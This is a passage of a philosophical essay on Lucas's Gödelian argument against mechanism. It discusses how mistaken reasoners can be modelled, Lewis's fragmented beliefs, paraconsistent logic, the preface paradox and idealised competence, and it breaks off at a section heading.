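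In sense (b), the program has to produce 45 by the same process as the pupil, so storing the answer "45" isn't enough. We can describe the program in PA, and its mistake doesn't make that description false or affect PA's soundness. Slips are harder to model. A program with a random element might make them as often as the pupil does, but an exact model has to produce each one when she does, so it would have to include whatever causes them.

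In sense (c), we can discard slips, because the idealised reasoner doesn't make them. But the pupil's bug isn't a slip, since she would still answer 45 with unlimited paper and perfect concentration. To get 35 from the idealisation, we would have to appeal to other things she accepts, such as that adding 17 to the answer should give back 52, and decide that these count for more than her subtraction rule. Whether anyone is entitled to idealise a reasoner in this way is disputed.

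If we have a program in sense (b), we also have a system in sense (a), made from the program's operations. The reverse doesn't hold, since many different programs can print the same sentences. We can't tell from either kind of model which of the reasoner's assertions she would keep on reflection, and sense (c) depends on that.

### Lucas and the argument from levels

J. R. Lucas argues against mechanism, the thesis that a computer program can reproduce the mind or its mathematical output. His argument moves from sense (b) to sense (a). In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) first turns the machine's operations into a formal system, then says that the conclusions the machine can produce "as being true" correspond to the system's theorems. If the system is consistent, the machine can't produce the system's Gödel sentence, which Lucas thinks a rational being can see to be true.

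A machine can carry out its operations perfectly and still print contradictions, so the first step doesn't guarantee consistency. Lucas considered only machines that couldn't "prove" anything untrue, which rules out a program that subtracts like the pupil. He let his machines choose at random between operations, but only where no choice could lead to inconsistency.

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect first read at a conference in 1990, Lucas (2003) answers Daniel Dennett, Douglas Hofstadter and Robert Kirk, who thought he had confused two levels of description. One is the machine's basic operations, and the other is the input and output that are supposed to represent the mind. For example, the computer running the subtraction program works out 7 − 2 and 5 − 1 correctly, and these steps produce a false answer to 52 − 17. Hofstadter thought that in an artificial intelligence, logical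 reasoning might emerge from the program's workings without anyone having programmed it in. He saw no particular reason to expect such reasoning to follow the strict rules of textbook logic.

The two levels also have different Gödel sentences. A program might have a single instruction, to print the Gödel sentence of PA. PA proves that the program prints this sentence, but if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove the sentence. So a machine can print the Gödel sentence of the theory we use to describe it. Lucas's argument needs the Gödel sentence of the system in sense (a), whose theorems are the machine's assertions.

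A machine that makes mistakes may be able to print its own Gödel sentence. For a machine M, Gödel's method of self-reference lets us construct a sentence G that is true exactly when M never prints G. If M prints G, then G is false, so only a machine that sometimes prints falsehoods can print its own Gödel sentence. Lucas would reply that such a machine is inconsistent. That follows if the sentences M prints include enough arithmetic and are closed under logical consequence, because M would then also print a sentence stating that it prints G, which contradicts G. If they aren't closed, M may have printed a false sentence without contradicting itself.

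Lucas answered the argument from levels by arguing that a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into the machine's basic instructions, is entirely deterministic. A sequence of operations described in one language has a unique description in the other, so we can describe the machine in the higher-level language. He added that a machine that represents a mind must be able to do simple arithmetic, so Gödel's theorem applies at this level.

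He is right about compilers, but a compiler translates one description of the process into another. In either language, the pupil's program is a set of instructions for subtracting the smaller digit from the larger, and it doesn't contain the claim that 52 − 17 = 45. The output becomes that claim only when somebody takes it as an assertion, so translating the program can't show that its assertions are consistent.

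Lucas's reply to another of Dennett's complaints is stronger. Dennett objected to treating people as theorem-proving machines, since people joke, make slips of the tongue, nod instead of speaking, and "utter all kinds of nonsense and contradictions". Lucas agreed that proving theorems is only part of what people do, but held that a complete model must include it. Many people can recognise basic truths of arithmetic and assert them when asked. He wondered who would believe that a machine represented a graduate if it couldn't pass O-level maths, an exam English pupils used to take at about sixteen.

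This reply rightly concerns what the machine asserts. If a machine's assertions are consistent, include enough arithmetic and are closed under logical consequence, Gödel's theorem applies to them, whatever happens at the level below. So the argument from levels doesn't refute Lucas by itself, but it does show that he needs a separate argument that the assertions are consistent, because he can't infer this from the machinery working in an orderly way. The examination also isn't a fair test for every model, since an exact model of a pupil who would fail it should fail too.

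C. H. Whiteley (1962) tried to apply Lucas's argument to Lucas himself with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he is inconsistent. If he can't consistently assert it, the sentence is a truth that he can't consistently assert. Other people can assert it consistently, just as PA can describe M without sharing M's contradictions. Whiteley's sentence mentions only assertion, so Lucas might reply that he can see its truth without asserting it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hofstadter made a similar argument in 1981 and claimed that we wouldn't even believe such a sentence. Martin and Engleman (1990) defended Lucas against Hofstadter on this point.

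### Everything a person ever says

A person asserts only finitely many sentences in a lifetime. David Boyer pointed out in 1983 that a machine can therefore represent, after the event, the entire output of Lucas, of the dancer Fred Astaire, or of anyone else. For sentences, the program only has to contain the complete list, including any mistakes and contradictions, and print it in order. If sense (a) covers only the sentences that a person actually asserts, then every reasoner has an exact model, however confused they are. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a finite list isn't closed under logical consequence.

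Lucas agreed that a finite record is easy to simulate. He wrote that a computer could show a complete film of his life after his death, but that the important question was whether a machine could copy him while he was alive and could still do many different things. He compared describing a mind by what it has actually done to describing causes by listing which events have followed which. Such a list leaves out what would have happened in other circumstances.

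The subtraction studies support him on this. A program that stores a pupil's answers to twenty problems matches them perfectly but doesn't predict her next answer. Infinitely many other programs also match those twenty answers but give different answers to later problems. The smaller-from-larger rule predicts what she will write for new problems, and its predictions can turn out to be wrong. A list can be stored for any pupil and will match her answers, so its accuracy isn't evidence about how she thinks.

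But the things living people could still say include mistakes. Given enough sums, Lucas would eventually have got one wrong, and he would probably have given up if asked to multiply two numbers with a million digits each. His argument requires a consistent reasoner with an unlimited command of arithmetic. To treat his own potential output as the work of such a reasoner, he has to set aside his slips and his limits of time and memory, which takes him from sense (a) to sense (c).

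Lucas thought some idealisation was allowable. The logician Hao Wang granted that we expect a person to be able to go on and do more, but found this sense of infinite potentiality hard to capture. Lucas agreed, and this was why he had framed his argument as a challenge, in which the mechanist proposes a particular machine and Lucas looks for something a mind can do but the machine can't.

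## Does one contradiction make a reasoner believe everything?

A mechanist could answer Lucas's challenge with a machine that contradicts itself, since people do too. Lucas objected that such a machine would affirm anything, and in classical logic every sentence does follow from a contradiction. Yet people who contradict themselves still deny that 0 = 1. Mark Colyvan illustrated this with a joke, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*: the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves both is and isn't a member of itself, and therefore the Riemann hypothesis is true. The inference is valid in classical logic, but no mathematics journal would accept it as a proof.

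Philosophers have offered three main explanations for why people with contradictory beliefs don't believe everything: they draw only some of the consequences of their beliefs, they keep conflicting beliefs apart, or the right logic doesn't include explosion, the rule that anything follows from a contradiction.

### Consequences that nobody draws

In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) asks how rational someone must be to have beliefs at all. Jaakko Hintikka's logic of belief assumes that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Nobody could do this, because any belief has infinitely many consequences, and most of them are too long to state in a lifetime. Even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy could not work through them all before the heat death of the universe.

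Cherniak also rejects the view that someone's beliefs are exactly the sentences they would affirm, even if they infer nothing from them, because it would leave us unable to predict what people do. Suppose a woman lives below a dam, doesn't want to drown, and affirms both "If it rains, the dam will break" and "It is raining". If she never drew conclusions like "The dam will break", however useful they were, we would have no reason to expect her to run. Cherniak would say that she doesn't really believe what she affirms.

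His own condition lies in between, and requires a believer to make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful given their beliefs and desires. They must also remove some of the inconsistencies that arise among their beliefs, but not necessarily all. Cherniak thinks it would be irrational even to aim at perfect consistency, because looking for every inconsistency would take time that people need for more urgent things.

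This works well for contradictions that nobody has noticed. Gottlob Frege spent years developing arithmetic from axioms that implied a contradiction, but he had not concluded that 0 = 1 by the time Bertrand Russell pointed out the contradiction to him in 1902.

Once someone has noticed the contradiction, difficulty can't be what stops them from inferring everything, because explosion then needs only two short steps. The better explanation is that the inference is useless. The same two steps lead to "The dam will break" and to "The dam will not break", so they don't help the woman decide whether to run.

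The drawback of Cherniak's account is that it's vague about which inferences a believer will make. Daniel Dennett had asked what could guide the choice of a standard below perfection. Cherniak answers from psychology that people are more likely to make easy inferences and to combine beliefs that they have in mind at the same time. Suppose a man is practising the trumpet and knows that the noise infuriates his landlord. It would be very odd for him not to expect trouble if he has both facts in mind, but much less odd if he hasn't put them together.

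### Lewis's street and railway

David Lewis made the separation of beliefs the whole explanation. In *Logic for Equivocators* (Lewis, 1982), he describes three things he used to believe about Princeton:

- Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
- The railway nearby runs roughly north–south.
- The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. If the street is within 20 degrees of east–west and the railway is within 20 degrees of north–south, the angle between them is at least 50 degrees. They then aren't roughly parallel, so the three beliefs can't all be true.

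Lewis explains that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Each fragment was consistent, and he never used all of them at once.

| Fragment | Beliefs in it | What also follows |
|---|---|---|
| Street | The street runs roughly east–west; the two are roughly parallel | The railway does not run roughly north–south |
| Railway | The railway runs roughly north–south; the two are roughly parallel | The street does not run roughly east–west |

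To derive that the moon is made of cheese, Lewis would have had to combine the two fragments. The railway fragment implies "The railway runs roughly north–south, or the moon is made of cheese", and the street fragment implies that the railway doesn't run roughly north–south. Together, these imply that the moon is made of cheese. But neither fragment implies it alone, and Lewis never reasoned from a mixture of the two.

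On this account, a person believes whatever at least one fragment implies. Lewis suspects that each fragment is closed under classical logic, including explosion, which does no harm as long as the fragment is consistent. But the person's beliefs as a whole aren't closed in this way. Lewis believed that the street ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel, but he didn't believe the conjunction of all three. A person who believes a single premise also believes whatever follows from it, since the inference can't mix fragments. When an inference has two or more premises, the person may believe each of them but not the conclusion, even in the step from A and B to "A and B".

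We could be stricter and count something as a belief only if every fragment implies it. This would remove the inconsistency, but it would also mean that Lewis didn't believe the street ran roughly east–west, although he would have said it did if asked.

A fragmented reasoner is easy to describe formally. If each fragment is a formal system, a machine can list the theorems of all of them in turn. The machine's operations then define a single formal system whose theorems are exactly what the reasoner believes. This system can prove both a sentence and its negation without proving every sentence, because it has no rule for combining theorems from different fragments.

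It is hard to find out where the fragments begin and end. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, recommends such models for cases in which people can use information for some purposes but not for others, and he lists how to build them among the open problems. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, gives an example. Someone learns that bad weather has cancelled afternoon classes, walks to the gym to use the free time, finds it closed, and thinks "Of course". He already had all the information he needed to stay at home. It is easy to explain this afterwards by placing the gym and the weather in separate fragments, just as it is easy to invent a faulty subtraction rule that fits one wrong answer, so the explanation needs independent support. Lai finds some in research on memory, which suggests that people store information in partitions and can't search all of it at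 once.

Lewis's account predicts that an inconsistency will be hard to keep once a reasoner brings the fragments together. Lewis changed his own beliefs as soon as he put them together, and came to think that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

But people sometimes keep using a theory that they know is inconsistent. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, an electron orbits the nucleus without radiating energy, but Maxwell's equations, also part of the theory, imply that it must radiate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) points out, physicists didn't infer every claim about electrons from this contradiction. Bryson Brown and Graham Priest explain such cases with a more elaborate kind of fragmentation, in which a theory is split into consistent "chunks" and only certain results may pass between them. Other logicians change the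 logic instead.

### A logic without explosion

Logicians call a logic paraconsistent if it doesn't let us derive every sentence from a contradiction. One of the simplest is LP, the "logic of paradox", which Priest presented in 1979. It has three truth values: true only, false only, and both true and false. The rules for "not", "and" and "or" sound entirely ordinary:

- "not-A" is true if A is false, and false if A is true;
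- "A and B" is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false;
- "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, and false if both parts are false.

A sentence holds if its value is "true only" or "both". An inference is valid if its conclusion holds whenever all its premises hold. In the table below, B stands for any sentence that is false only, such as "The moon is made of cheese".

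| A | not-A | A and not-A | A or B | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true only | false only | false only | true only | false only |
| **both** | **both** | **both** | **both** | **false only** |
| false only | true only | false only | false only | false only |

In the middle row, A, not-A and their conjunction all hold, but B doesn't, so B doesn't follow from the contradiction. The classical proof of explosion first derives "A or B" from A, then derives B from "A or B" and not-A. The first step is still valid, but the second fails in this row. It assumes that not-A rules out A and leaves only B, which isn't so when A is both true and false.

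LP loses this last inference, disjunctive syllogism, everywhere. A detective who knows that the butler or the gardener did it, and that the butler didn't, can no longer conclude by logic alone that the gardener did. LP also loses the step from A and "if A then B" to B, if "if A then B" means "not-A or B", because in the middle row both premises hold and B still fails. Many paraconsistent logicians therefore add a different "if". Priest allows disjunctive syllogism in subjects where contradictions don't arise or are unlikely, as Peña explains in *Graham Priest's 'Dialectheism'*. The detective can then conclude that the gardener did it, but first has to judge whether the case is likely to involve contradictions.

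Priest also wants such a logic because he thinks some contradictions are true. One example is the sentence "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then it isn't true; if it isn't true, then things are as it describes, so it is true. Logicians have tried for centuries to avoid this contradiction, but Priest accepts that the sentence is both true and not true.

Lewis replied that no truth could have a true negation. He admitted that this was dogmatic and that he couldn't defend it, because Priest had questioned every premise he might have started from. But he found another use for LP, in which "both" means "true in one sense and false in another". If Scrooge is at the riverbank and not at a financial bank, then "Scrooge is at the bank" is both. A careless reasoner who switched senses halfway through an argument could use disjunctive syllogism to "prove" anything. LP protects people who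 can't be sure that they have removed every ambiguity.

Timothy Smiley argues against Priest in *Can Contradictions Be True?* (Smiley and Priest, 1993). Classical logicians hold that accepting not-A commits a person to rejecting A. Priest denies this, although he agrees that nobody can both accept and reject A. Smiley doubts that Priest's "not" then has the meaning the ordinary word gets from its use in disagreement. Priest answers that they agree that negation swaps truth and falsity, and disagree only about how it relates to denial and rejection.

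Smiley also constructs a sentence S, which reads "S is false only". If S is true, or both true and false, then things are as S describes, so S is false only. If S is false only, then things are again as S describes, so S is true. In every case S has "false" as its only value and also has the value "true", which makes truth and falsity the same value and every sentence true. Smiley concludes that Priest would have to stop treating truth values as objects, which means giving up tables like the one above.

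We can model a mistaken reasoner without settling this dispute, because "both" can mean that the reasoner accepts the sentence and its negation, and neither has to be true. Lewis objects even to this, because under the middle row the reasoner must also accept "A and not-A". He had believed each of his three sentences about Princeton without believing their conjunction. His objection holds for people who haven't put their conflicting beliefs together. LP is more plausible for the rare person who has done so and openly affirms the contradiction.

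### The preface paradox

In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) describes a writer who believes every statement in his new book. Readers have found errors in all his earlier books, so he also believes, and admits in the preface, that at least one statement in this book is false. Each belief seems reasonable, but they can't all be true.

Suppose the book makes 100 claims, each has a 99 per cent chance of being true, and the claims are independent of one another. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 37 per cent. So the chance of at least one error is about 63 per cent. The author's admission is probably true, though less probable than any single claim in the book. In a book with 459 such claims, it would be just as probable as each of them. (Independence matters here. If the claims all stood or fell together, the chance of an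 error would be only 1 per cent.)

Richard Foley and David Christensen both conclude that it can be rational to have inconsistent beliefs. On their view, a rational person's degrees of confidence must be coherent, and the author's are coherent, since he or she is 99 per cent confident of each claim and 63 per cent confident that at least one is wrong. Logic still constrains these degrees. Christensen, in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, suggests that being more confident of P than of "P or Q" is a failing much like believing P while disbelieving "P or Q". But it doesn't follow that someone who believes each of 100 claims should believe that all of them are true, since the chance of that is only 37 per cent.

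We can still refute people by showing that their beliefs conflict, because the probabilities limit who can reply that they are only being modest. If several claims can't all be true, at least one must be false, so their chances of error must add up to at least 100 per cent. At least one of Lewis's three beliefs therefore had a chance of error of a third or more. He couldn't reasonably have been 99 per cent confident of each, and he was right to change his mind. Someone can reasonably be 99 per cent confident of every member of a conflicting set only if the set has at least 100 members.

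Makinson at first took a stricter view. He thought that each of the author's beliefs was rational but that the collection was not, and that the author would have to change something to make it so. He didn't recommend a particular change, and none looks attractive, since the author would have to either abandon a claim that is almost certainly true or withdraw the admission of error and ignore the record of earlier books. Nearly fifty years later, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) accepted that inconsistent belief can be rational and proposed criteria for when to keep it. He also called the step from A and B to "A and B" a "lossy" rule. Two claims that are each 99 per cent certain may be only 98 per cent certain together, and the loss grows with every claim we add.

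Other philosophers deny that the author's beliefs are both inconsistent and all rational. Lai reports that Dana Nelkin, Sharon Ryan and Keith DeRose think that none of the author's claims is fully justified. This view keeps the author's justified beliefs consistent, but if a 99 per cent chance of being true isn't enough to justify a belief, few beliefs about history or science would be justified. Jacquette, in *Logic of the Preface Paradox*, removes the conflict by indexing the two claims differently. He describes the author as finding it highly probable both that everything in the book is true and that it contains errors. These can't both be highly probable, because their probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, but Makinson's author needs to be confident only of each claim individually.

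Lai's own solution has two cases. If the author's beliefs are fragmented, as ordinary people's are, they aren't required to be consistent as a whole. If they are unified, she sees every claim and its justification at once, so she has no good reason to expect an error. Lai concludes that in either case, the author doesn't have inconsistent beliefs that are all rational.

Neither half of the dilemma is convincing. Lewis called his beliefs inconsistent even though they were fragmented, so fragmentation at most excuses an inconsistency and doesn't remove it. A unified author who could survey all her evidence at once would still be only 99 per cent sure of each claim, and could calculate a 63 per cent chance of an error somewhere. Lai answers that taking such doubts seriously would force us to doubt everything, including whether there is still furniture in the room we just left. But a burglar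 is very unlikely to have emptied the room within a minute, while this book more likely than not contains an error.

### What admitting an error does to consistency

Foley and Christensen have the stronger argument, but the author's admission does have a disadvantage. Before she wrote the preface, there was a 37 per cent chance that everything she asserted was true. The preface is probably true, but adding it reduces that chance to zero, because if all 100 claims are true, the preface is false.

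She could have made a weaker admission without contradicting herself. Both "I could be wrong about any of this" and "There is a 63 per cent chance of an error somewhere" are compatible with every claim in the book.

Even with the stronger admission, no two of her 101 statements contradict each other. A contradiction appears only if someone joins the 100 claims into a single sentence, which is the sentence she denies in the preface. So a formal system whose theorems are just her statements is consistent, though it must be unsound. If we add the rules of classical logic, the system proves every sentence.

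PA* also includes the claim that it contains an error, yet it stays consistent even with all the classical rules. Under those rules the author would contradict herself, because her claims are a finite list and the rule for "and" joins them into the sentence she denies. An exact model of her must restrict that rule, since she will join a few of her claims but not all 100.

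## Are mistakes breakdowns or part of the system?

The preface writer knows that her book contains errors, but not where they are. Lucas admitted that he too made mistakes, and even contradicted himself. But he denied that these contradictions belonged to the system that a mechanist would have to describe, and his argument against mechanism fails without this denial.

### Where the argument needs consistency

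In numbered steps, the argument that Lucas published in 1961 goes like this:

1. A mechanist specifies a machine M and claims that it is a complete model of a mind, say Lucas's.
2. The sentences that M can produce as true are the theorems of a formal system S.
3. S includes simple arithmetic, since Lucas can do arithmetic.
4. S is consistent.
5. By Gödel's theorem, S doesn't prove its Gödel sentence G, so M can't produce G as true.
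6. Lucas can see that G is true.
7. So Lucas can do something that M can't, and M is not a complete model of his mind.

Step 4 requires S to be consistent, because an inconsistent classical system proves every sentence by explosion, including G. Step 6 also requires Lucas to know that S is consistent. Gödel's reasoning alone gives only "if S is consistent, then G", and M can produce that sentence too. If the mechanist is right, S also describes Lucas's own arithmetic, so he has to know that he himself is consistent.

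A single slip can ruin step 4. Schwarz's *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* states the argument in terms of the mathematical sentences he accepts as true and everything they entail. Suppose someone accepts the axioms of arithmetic but also carelessly accepts that 7 × 8 = 54. The axioms entail that 7 × 8 is not 54, so the resulting set is inconsistent. Lucas therefore needs a reason to exclude slips from the set.

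The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two objections, which correspond to the two steps. The first is that we are inconsistent, and the second is that we can't establish our consistency even if we have it. Lucas credited the first to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had suggested to him in conversation that humans are inconsistent machines. He took the second from a 1957 text by the logician Hartley Rogers, who thought the argument would work only if people had some special attribute that let them assert their own consistency and still be consistent.

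### "Mistakes rather than set policies"

Lucas agreed that everyone is sometimes inconsistent, and that one inconsistency is enough to make a system inconsistent. He replied to Putnam that our inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". He compared them to the occasional malfunctions of a machine, which are not part of its normal scheme of operations. He offered two pieces of evidence:

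- We give up contradictions when we recognise them. If we were inconsistent machines, we would be content to affirm both halves.
- We are selective in what we assert. An inconsistent machine would be prepared to say anything, whereas we think that a person who will say anything has lost their mind.

He concluded that human beings are "not so much inconsistent as fallible".

Selectivity is weak evidence, because an inconsistent system can take a very long time to produce its first contradiction. Repeated squaring, starting from 2, gives 2, 4, 16, 256, 65536 and so on. In 1640 Pierre de Fermat believed that adding one to any of these numbers gives a prime. The first five results are prime, but in 1732 Leonhard Euler found that the sixth, 4294967297, is 641 × 6700417. Adding Fermat's belief to PA as an axiom therefore makes the system inconsistent. Yet someone reasoning from those axioms could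 have spent 92 years asserting that 2 + 2 = 4 and denying that 2 + 2 = 5 without meeting the contradiction.

A program that lists theorems by testing every string of symbols in order of length could take far longer. Suppose the language has 20 symbols and the program tests a billion billion strings every second. If it had started at the beginning of the universe, it would still be testing strings of 28 symbols, and it would not have found any contradiction whose shortest proof is longer than that.

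In his 1990 retrospect, Lucas discussed the suggestion that we are machines with an inconsistency this deep. He accepted that such a machine would in practice affirm some things and deny others, and that the Gödelian argument "can avail us nothing" against this position. He fell back on the argument that mechanists give reasons for their view, but if every mind is ultimately inconsistent, they are committed to the irrationality of argument and can't make a rational case for anything.

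A hidden contradiction undermines only the proofs that depend on it. Fermat's false belief didn't affect the theorems he proved without it, and a reader can check which premises a proof uses. A mechanist whose beliefs about large numbers contradict each other can still give a good argument about minds.

The other piece of evidence was that we withdraw contradictions, but a program can do this too. Lucas accepted in 1990 that any plausible machine model of a mind would constantly check for contradictions and revise its axioms when it found one, with precise instructions for how to check and what to revise first. He thought Gödel's theorem would still apply to such a machine, but that is a separate claim. Withdrawing contradictions therefore distinguishes us from a machine that prints every theorem of an inconsistent system, but not from machines in general. It also doesn't show that we have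 no contradictions left.

### When the policy is the mistake

Lucas's contrast between mistakes and policies leaves out policies that are themselves mistaken. One of the axioms of Frege's logic implied that for every property there is a collection of exactly the things that have it. Frege adopted this principle deliberately, published it and applied it correctly for years. Russell derived his contradiction by applying it, also correctly, to the property of not being a member of itself. In Turing's terms, Frege made an error of conclusion without an error of functioning.

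Lucas conceded a similar case in 1961. Naive set theory, which also assumes that every property determines a set, was "deeply embedded in common-sense ways of thinking" but turned out to be inconsistent. He allowed that the same could conceivably happen to simple arithmetic, and that we would then reject our axioms and try again to formulate the idea of number. If no system containing simple arithmetic could be free of contradiction, he thought we would have to abandon "the whole of thought".

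Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, compares hidden contradictions to bugs in a large program that works well in ordinary use. When the paradoxes of set theory appeared, mathematicians carried on in other fields without difficulty. Krajewski finds it very implausible that we are hopelessly inconsistent, but he regards consistency as an ideal that guides mathematicians, not something they can be absolutely sure of.

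Lucas replied to cases like Frege's in *Satan stultified* (2003, first published in 1968). When naive set theory failed, mathematicians replaced it with Ernst Zermelo's. Lucas inferred that a rational agent's output is a series of formal systems rather than a single one, with each replaced by a new one when somebody finds a contradiction in it.

This fits Frege's case much better than the comparison with a malfunctioning machine does, but it gives up step 4, because any system in the series, including the present one, might be inconsistent. Lucas added that the principle generating the series can't be formalised. If it could, a program might produce the whole series, and a mechanist would call that program the mind. His reason was "the Gödelian argument", but he can't use the conclusion of that argument to defend one of its premises.

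### Asking the mechanist

Lucas also tried to get the consistency of S without establishing it himself. Putnam had objected that he confused two claims:

- I can see that if S is consistent, then G is true.
- If S is consistent, then I can see that G is true.

S might be consistent without my knowing it. Lucas answered that the mechanist has to vouch for the machine. He would ask only whether M would affirm G.

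If the mechanist says yes, S is inconsistent, and Lucas dismisses M as a machine that would affirm anything. If the mechanist says no, there is at least one sentence that S doesn't prove, so S is consistent, G is true, and Lucas can assert G but M can't. A mechanist who doesn't know the answer "has not done his home-work properly".

The first answer returns to selectivity. M might be inconsistent only because of something as obscure as the factors of 4294967297, and still be a good model of how people talk and calculate. A mechanist who doesn't know whether M is consistent may have checked as much as anyone could, since no search can establish consistency. Krajewski's example is New Foundations, a set theory that W. V. Quine published in 1937. For decades, the best logicians could not determine whether it was consistent. Randall Holmes found a proof that it is, and Sky Wilshaw finished checking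 the proof by computer only in 2024.

### Hutton's probabilities

Hutton (2003), in *This Gödel is killing me*, first published in 1976, used probability to argue that nobody can know their own consistency. He began by counting the possible combinations of beliefs. A mind can accept a proposition, accept its negation, accept neither, or accept both, and only accepting both is inconsistent. Two propositions therefore give 16 combinations. Excluding the one in which the mind accepts nothing leaves 15, of which 7 are inconsistent. For n propositions, 3ⁿ − 1 of the 4ⁿ − 1 combinations are consistent, so with 17 propositions more than 99 per cent are inconsistent.

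Hutton immediately admitted that real minds don't choose among these combinations with equal probability, so the count doesn't show how likely anyone is to be inconsistent. It also covers only cases where someone believes both a proposition and its direct negation, so it would miss the inconsistency in Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton.

His main argument concerns what it would mean to know that one is consistent. Let C be "I am consistent", let L be Lucas's reasons for believing it, and let F be some evidence against it. Hutton assumes that if Lucas knows C, its probability given L must be 1. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives:

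P(C given L and F) = P(C given L) × P(F given L and C) ÷ P(F given L)

The first term on the right is 1. If L already makes C certain, adding C to L can't change the probability of F, so the other two terms are equal and cancel. The result is 1 whatever F is, so Lucas would have to remain certain that he was consistent however many contradictions other people reported in his work.

Hutton compares him to a gambler who is an excellent logician and has lost all his money, but "just knows" that he will win eventually. The gambler could assure us just as confidently that mathematics is consistent. Hutton concludes that he doesn't know whether he himself is consistent.

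In a 1976 rejoinder, also titled *This Gödel is killing me*, Lucas (2003) objected that people don't pick up beliefs independently, because they decide whether to accept a new proposition by comparing it with what they already believe. This is a good reply to the count, but Hutton had already given up the count, and comparing beliefs removes only the contradictions that people notice.

Lucas also denied that knowledge requires certainty. I can know the time of the next train from the timetable, even though the train might have been derailed on its way. He is right, so Hutton's main argument fails. But according to Panu Raatikainen, Lucas's key claim is that Gödel's results refute mechanism with mathematical certainty. If Lucas's knowledge that he is consistent is no more certain than his knowledge of a train time, then neither is his knowledge that mechanism is false.

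By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent machine of the relevant kind can't produce the sentence that expresses its own consistency. Lucas argued in 1961 that a mind that is not a machine can still assert its own consistency. But a mechanist who hears him assert his could conclude either that he is not a machine or that he is an inconsistent one. Lucas noted that some philosophers would draw the second conclusion about anyone who vehemently insists that they are consistent.

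### Must thinkers assume that they are consistent?

Lucas also argued, with what he described as a "Kantian flavour", that thinking would be impossible unless we took our own consistency for granted. We can't prove it, any more than we can prove that other people have minds or that the future will be like the past, but few people seriously doubt such things. In 1968 he had called this assumption "an act of faith", and also a decision, because we resolve to distinguish truth from falsehood and not to affirm just anything.

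The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we might have to assume we are consistent and still be inconsistent. Frege reasoned very well for years while wrongly assuming he was consistent, and he was as determined as anyone to avoid contradictions. When Russell wrote to him about a contradiction in his system, Frege tried to repair the axiom responsible, but later logicians found that his repair didn't work either.

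### Competence and performance

If Lucas can't show that actual people are consistent, he might argue that the question shouldn't be about actual people. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar distinction between a speaker's competence, which is their knowledge of the language, and their performance, which is what they actually say and understand. Performance also depends on memory, attention and distractions. Someone who says "The key to the cabinets are missing" usually knows the rule for matching verbs to subjects, and would correct the sentence if they heard it played back. Performance can also fall short of competence when people try to understand a sentence. "The letter the clerk the manager hired lost arrived" follows the rules of English, but most people can't understand it at first. It means that the letter arrived after being lost by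 a clerk whom the manager had hired.

We can describe the bookkeeper who wrote 105621 in the same way. She knows how to carry but forgot to once. A theory of her competence in arithmetic would include the method of carrying and leave out the lapse, much as Lucas wanted to leave out malfunctions.

But a theory of competence describes the rules people have, good or bad. The pupil with the smaller-from-larger bug has a competence too, and Frege's included his axiom. This problem hardly arises in linguistics, because the rules speakers share largely determine what is correct in their language. The rules people follow in arithmetic don't determine what 52 − 17 is, so a pupil who follows a bad rule perfectly still gets the wrong answer.

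The distinction doesn't favour Lucas over the mechanist either. In *Diagonal Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, Kashtan (2020) points out that Chomsky explains linguistic competence by an abstract computational system in the mind. A mechanist could explain arithmetical competence in the same way.

### Which idealised reasoner?

Shapiro (1998), in *Incompleteness, Mechanism, and Optimism*, argued that no plausible version of mechanism is "sufficiently precise to be undermined by the incompleteness theorems". As Kashtan explains, Shapiro was objecting to all the idealisations needed to apply the theorems to people and machines. Kashtan adds that this should be little comfort to mechanists, who presumably want their view to be true as well as hard to refute. But Lucas also has to idealise, so he must say which reasoner he means and why it makes no errors.

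In Shapiro's summary of the debate, the mechanist's machine has to produce all and only the arithmetical truths that one human, or all human mathematicians together, "will ever or can ever know". This leaves open whose knowledge the machine must match, and whether that means what they will know or what they can know.

Boyer's finite list is enough to model what people *will* know, but to model what they *can* know, we have to decide which of their limits to remove. Removing only death would add more mistakes, since someone who makes one slip in every thousand sums would make a thousand in a million. We would have to remove slips as well, and false principles like Frege's would still remain.

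It also matters whether we model one person or everyone. If we pool what all mathematicians have believed, the result is inconsistent, because Fermat believed that 4294967297 is prime and Euler proved that it isn't. Horsten (2005), in *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*, notes that Lucas, like Gödel, has an ideal individual in mind. D. Coder objected in 1969 that many people can't understand Gödel's theorem, so Lucas had shown at most that a few competent logicians are not machines. Lucas replied that it is merely more obvious that logicians are not machines. He also thought that someone who couldn't work out a machine's Gödel sentence could get help from other mathematicians, who would have their own interest in defeating the machine.

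The word "know" conceals another choice. Nobody can know a falsehood, so the set of things that a person can know is consistent by definition. But the definition removes the errors without giving the person any means of finding them. Frege could not have picked out the part of his logic that he really knew, because the false axiom seemed to him to belong to it. (Penrose later tried to mark off such a part, by counting only the claims that mathematicians regard as beyond doubt.)

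Some writers simply stipulate an idealised mind. *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) sets aside the limitations and defects of actual minds and considers only what the idealised mind can do in principle. It follows Peter Koellner, who compares the mathematical outputs of the idealised human mind with those of an idealised finite machine. This gives logicians a precise question, but Koellner stresses that he doesn't think it adequately captures what people mean when they ask whether the mind can be mechanised.

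### In defence of the idealisation

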